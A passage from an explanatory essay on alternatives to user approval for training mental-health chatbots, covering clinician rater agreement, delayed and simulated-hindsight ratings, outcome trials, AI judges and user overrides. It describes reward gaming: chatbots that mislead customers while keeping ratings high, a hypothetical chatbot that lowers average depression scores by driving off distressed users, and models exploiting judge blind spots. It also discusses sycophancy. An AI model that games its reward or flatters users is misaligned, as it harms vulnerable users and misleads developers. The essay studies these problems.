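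The raters in the two studies also had different tasks. OpenAI's experts decided whether an answer was desirable, while the psychiatrists used eight five-point scales. The ICC drops when one rater is uniformly stricter than the others, even though a strict and a lenient rater might choose the same answer from a pair. Some of the disagreement that Jafari and colleagues found might therefore disappear in paired comparisons, but probably not all of it, since the psychiatrists seem to have understood the scales differently. One psychiatrist's scores for empathy and boundaries were strongly correlated (0.90), while another's were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

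### Narrow questions get better agreement

Agreement depends heavily on what clinicians have to judge. Six clinicians agreed well in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), where they rated 90 simulated conversations on 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked at least one direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts. Three clinicians also agreed well in *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026), where they marked specific errors in models' answers. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning a chatbot's replies were, and agreement was poor again.

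| Study | What the experts judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Eight broad qualities, from 1 to 5 | 0.09 to 0.30 |
| *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* | How concerning a reply was | 0.31 |
| Chi and colleagues | Whether and how strongly a reply endorsed the user's view | 0.40 |
| Bentley and colleagues | Specific safe and unsafe behaviours | 0.77 |
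| *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* | Specific errors and qualities | 0.63 to 0.91 |

The studies used different statistics, so only the large differences mean much.

A detailed form produces agreement partly by settling contested questions in advance. On the form that Bentley and colleagues used, a chatbot that never reminds the user it is an AI is "suboptimal" but unlikely to cause harm, a point on which the safety-minded psychiatrist and the strictest one disagreed. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and received feedback on their ratings between batches. Their agreement therefore shows that trained people can apply this standard consistently, but not that the standard is right.

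A developer could average ratings from more experts. If other psychiatrists differed in the same way as these three, the average of nine ratings would have a reliability of about 0.77, which counts as excellent. Jafari and colleagues object that the average may not correspond to any coherent approach to care. They would rather developers ask experts to state their approach before rating, keep the differences in the data, and treat strong disagreement as a sign that a case needs human review or more cautious behaviour.

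### The same person, later

Dana may judge her conversation very differently once she has recovered. Relying on her later opinion would also avoid imposing a stranger's idea of good care on her.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested delayed ratings with eight people, who used a browser extension for two weeks. The extension asked for a rating after conversations on subjects such as travel or homework. When it later detected an email similar to the conversation in the person's inbox, it showed them the old conversation and asked again, on average 44 hours after the first rating. Trust fell in 32 conversations and rose in 8. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy no longer existed.

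Of the five qualities, only trust changed by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence, and it comes from eight people whose conversations were mostly about homework. Participants gave a second rating to only 71 of the 182 conversations, although the researchers paid them and prompted them automatically. Some ratings may be missing only because no matching email arrived. Missing ratings would be far more worrying after a crisis, and a company that asked for a second rating along with deferred consent would get both from the same incomplete group of users.

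Simulating the outcome of a user's decision avoids the wait for the real one. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a simulated customer ask a shopping chatbot about products whose features the customer couldn't see. The customer decided whether to buy, and a language model then simulated the outcome, for example that the new television lacked the resolution the customer needed. After that, a simulated evaluator compared the chatbot's service with an alternative. The researchers trained one chatbot on these judgments and another on judgments made before the outcome was known, then tested both with 200 real people in ten invented shopping scenarios.

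| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the immediate ratings would have seen no real difference between a chatbot that misled its customers and one that didn't.

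The method works because it changes whose beliefs enter the judgment. Let U(s) be how well things turn out for the user if the true state of the world is s. In simplified form:

- foresight value = average of U(s) over what the user believes after the conversation
- hindsight value = average of U(s) over what a separate model predicts without having read the conversation

Suppose confronting the neighbours would be worth +10 to Dana if they were spying on her and −10 if they weren't. After the chatbot has agreed with her for an hour, she is 95% sure they are, so the foresight value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. If a separate model estimates the chance of spying at 1%, the hindsight value is 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 10 = −9.8. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by persuading Dana, but nothing it tells her changes the hindsight value.

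However, a customer in the shopping study can see that a television has the wrong resolution, and will accept that the purchase was a mistake. If Dana saw a simulated future in which the neighbours denied everything and called the police, she might well take it as proof that she was right about them. A rating given after the real outcome has the same flaw while the delusion lasts. Someone else would then have to judge the outcome, which brings back the problem of choosing a judge.

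The simulation also has to be roughly accurate. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians did only slightly better than chance at predicting suicide, so a model's forecast of what one suicidal person will do after one answer deserves little trust. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the forecast at least don't reward the chatbot for deception, because they don't depend on what it tells the user. But a consistent error, such as assuming that everyone who gets a helpline number calls it, would still train the chatbot toward the wrong behavior.

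### Measured outcomes

A developer could also measure whether people get better instead of asking for their opinions. Dartmouth researchers did this for Therabot, a therapy chatbot. According to *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, they randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to use Therabot or join a waiting list. The chatbot group got daily reminders for four weeks and kept access for another four. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports significant improvements in symptoms.

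The eight-week trial compared one chatbot with no chatbot, so it couldn't show which of the thousands of answers had helped. Training a reward model requires that information. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* points out that such trials also tend to leave out people with acute or high-risk conditions.

The rarest outcomes matter most and are the hardest to use. If 1% of users in crisis attempted suicide within a month, and a better chatbot lowered this to 0.8%, a trial would need about 35,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It isn't feasible to train a chatbot on such an outcome answer by answer.

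Some measures are available sooner. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* describes a planned trial of 320 patients with chronic back pain, in which reinforcement learning adjusts the type and intensity of each patient's support using feedback that includes daily step counts. A system like this gets new data every day and has relatively few options to choose from, whereas a chatbot chooses among countless possible sentences. The step count is still only a proxy, because a patient can walk further and be in just as much pain.

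Another possible replacement is whether the user goes on to contact someone who can help. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. A chatbot had suggested professional or crisis help to 89% of them, but those suggestions had no detectable link with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). People whose chatbot suggested a friend or relative had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.49). A survey can't establish cause, and people with supportive friends may be more likely to get that suggestion. Still, the results are a reason to doubt any standard that rewards every referral.

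A model may find a way to improve any measure a company rewards without helping anyone. Suppose a chatbot is rewarded for lowering its users' average score on a depression questionnaire. If 80 users score 10 and 20 users score 20, the average is 12. If the chatbot frustrates 15 of the 20 most depressed users until they leave, the average falls to 10.6, though nobody has recovered. Similarly, a chatbot rewarded when users contact doctors might learn to frighten people into calling one.

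Collecting outcome data is also more intrusive than asking for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The company has to keep a conversation linked to a person for weeks and ask about their symptoms, or get access to medical records. That seems acceptable for a few thousand volunteers who agreed in advance, and the company could learn from them whether a new version or a new standard helps people.

### Written standards and AI judges

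A company can write down what a good answer does and have an AI model check for it. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, trained a small chatbot this way, using a scale that supervisors of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) apply to human therapists. The chatbot held ten-message conversations with simulated patients, and an AI judge scored each one:

reward = sum of wᵢ · (skill scoreᵢ / 6) − sum of λⱼ · violationⱼ

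Each skill, such as collaboration or understanding, gets a score from 0 to 6. Each of four kinds of violation, including failure to address imminent danger, counts as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The weights w and λ set how much each item matters, and the formula doesn't include the patient's approval.

Clinicians' average skill ratings rose from 0.10 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, while safety violations fell from 0.38 to 0.20. According to the *TherapyGym* website, the clinicians didn't know which model had produced each conversation. This is one of the better results among the substitutes, but simulated patients can't get better or worse. Violations also still occurred at more than half their original rate, even after training aimed directly at them.

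The reward also left out two of the eleven skills because two human experts had disagreed too much when scoring them. One was guided discovery, in which a therapist uses questions to help patients reach their own conclusions, and the other was the use of CBT techniques. Dropping these unreliable scores was sensible, but it left the chatbot with no direct incentive to learn two central parts of the therapy.

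AI judges can match experts fairly closely. In the study by Chi and colleagues, two AI judges agreed with the average of two trained raters on endorsement at 0.63 and 0.65, higher than the trained raters' agreement with each other. This doesn't mean the AI judges are better than the experts, because averaging two people's ratings removes some of their individual quirks. The AI judges are still useful, since lay raters often overlook endorsement. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, an AI judge agreed with the clinicians' majority verdict at 0.81. *VERA-MH* (2026), a later paper on the same test, reports agreement of 0.78 between AI judges.

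Judges that agree can still share a blind spot, and a chatbot trained against a judge will tend to exploit its blind spots. The vetoes in the simulations by Williams and colleagues failed partly because the judge missed subtle steering. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more ordinary problem, in which a model trained on tasks that required questions to the user began asking needless questions elsewhere. The developers added one grader that penalised unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions, and another that penalised withholding an answer. These penalties suit a request for a recipe, but if applied without exceptions, they could discourage a chatbot from asking a suicidal person whether they are safe.

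High scores from AI judges should be interpreted carefully. On OpenAI's test of emotional reliance, the share of acceptable answers rose from 51% to 98% between two versions of ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's guides shape both the training and the measurement, so the score mainly shows that the model learned to follow the company's policy.

### People who have been through a crisis

Clinicians aren't the only people who could decide what the standard contains. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, carers and peer support workers may have different ideas about how a chatbot should behave. Before Bentley and colleagues tested their form, its developers invited comments from people with experience of mental illness or suicidal thoughts, as well as from clinicians and AI companies. Commenting on a draft gives people much less power than writing it. No published trial seems to have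 tested a chatbot trained on standards set by a panel of such people.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* gives some idea of what a panel might ask for. Participants rated seven qualities of emotional support from a chatbot. Honesty about uncertainty and limits came first, with 88% calling it very or extremely important. Respectful pushback scored higher than emotional warmth, which came last but still had a high average. Of the fifteen chatbot behaviours in the survey, participants rejected sycophancy most firmly. People in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rewarded nearly the opposite. Some of the contrast may come from people giving the sensible answer in a survey, but it also suggests that people endorse better standards in general than they apply to their own quarrels.

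The choice of panel members would matter a great deal. The survey asked what a chatbot should do when someone discloses suicidal thoughts. The researchers measured how much higher each person ranked crisis resources or a human handover, on average, than continued conversation. The difference was 1.30 ranks among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among those who had had them, and 0.07 among those with at least two markers of high risk. A panel of people who had never been suicidal would probably write a rule that suicidal users don't want. A panel of survivors would also be biased, because it can't include anyone who died.

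### Who may overrule the user?

Each of these substitutes can conflict with what the user wants at the time. Nepal and colleagues describe a simulated conversation in which a user disclosed suicidal thoughts, received crisis numbers and replied that they would rather keep talking. Claude Opus 5 agreed and wrote that it was "not going anywhere". It checked whether the user was safe but stopped recommending outside help.

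The first reason to respect the refusal is that the person has a right to make it. An adult with decision-making capacity can turn down medical treatment, and a helpline is a smaller matter. The user may also know something the developer doesn't, such as what happened the last time they called. In the survey, 21% said they had turned to AI partly because they feared what would happen if they told a professional. Disagreement among psychiatrists weakens any claim that an expert obviously knows better. Insisting can also drive users away, and those with no other support may then talk to nobody. AI was the only support for 16% of the respondents, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

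The case for overruling a person's wish to be left alone is that the wish may pass by morning, while death is irreversible. Satisfaction can also hide harm. Respondents with suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit from AI as the others, but more harm. Among the 21 people with an inpatient stay in the past year, 90% reported that a chatbot had normalised a harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief, compared with 44% of those without active suicidal thoughts. The group is small, and illness may affect what people notice or remember. Still, a developer who relied only on these users' approval would serve them badly.

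Overruling a user's preference needs more justification the more it imposes on them. Leaving Dana's thumbs up out of training takes nothing from her, so it needs little. Declining to confirm her belief about the router doesn't force her to do anything, and her preference can't make the belief true. Repeating a referral she has refused is a greater imposition, and contacting someone against her will is a far greater one, so each needs a stronger reason and better evidence of danger. The user's own wishes should count for a lot on matters such as tone or how often to mention a helpline.

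A chatbot can also respect a refusal without dropping the subject. In the tests by Nepal and colleagues, the four Claude models rarely kept recommending outside help, but they asked about safety in nearly every reply. A chatbot could ask Martin what is stopping him from calling anyone, though very few of the replies included that kind of question. Nobody has yet tested which of these approaches leads more people to get help.

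Dana, when she is well, has the best claim to overrule her own judgment when she is ill. On an ordinary day, a user could tell the chatbot what to do if they stop sleeping or start to feel watched: whom to suggest calling, how bluntly to disagree, and how many times to bring it up. This would resemble the self-binding directives that most respondents with bipolar disorder favoured in the survey by Gergel and colleagues. Someone in a first episode would have had no reason to leave instructions, so the chatbot would have to use a standard that other people wrote.
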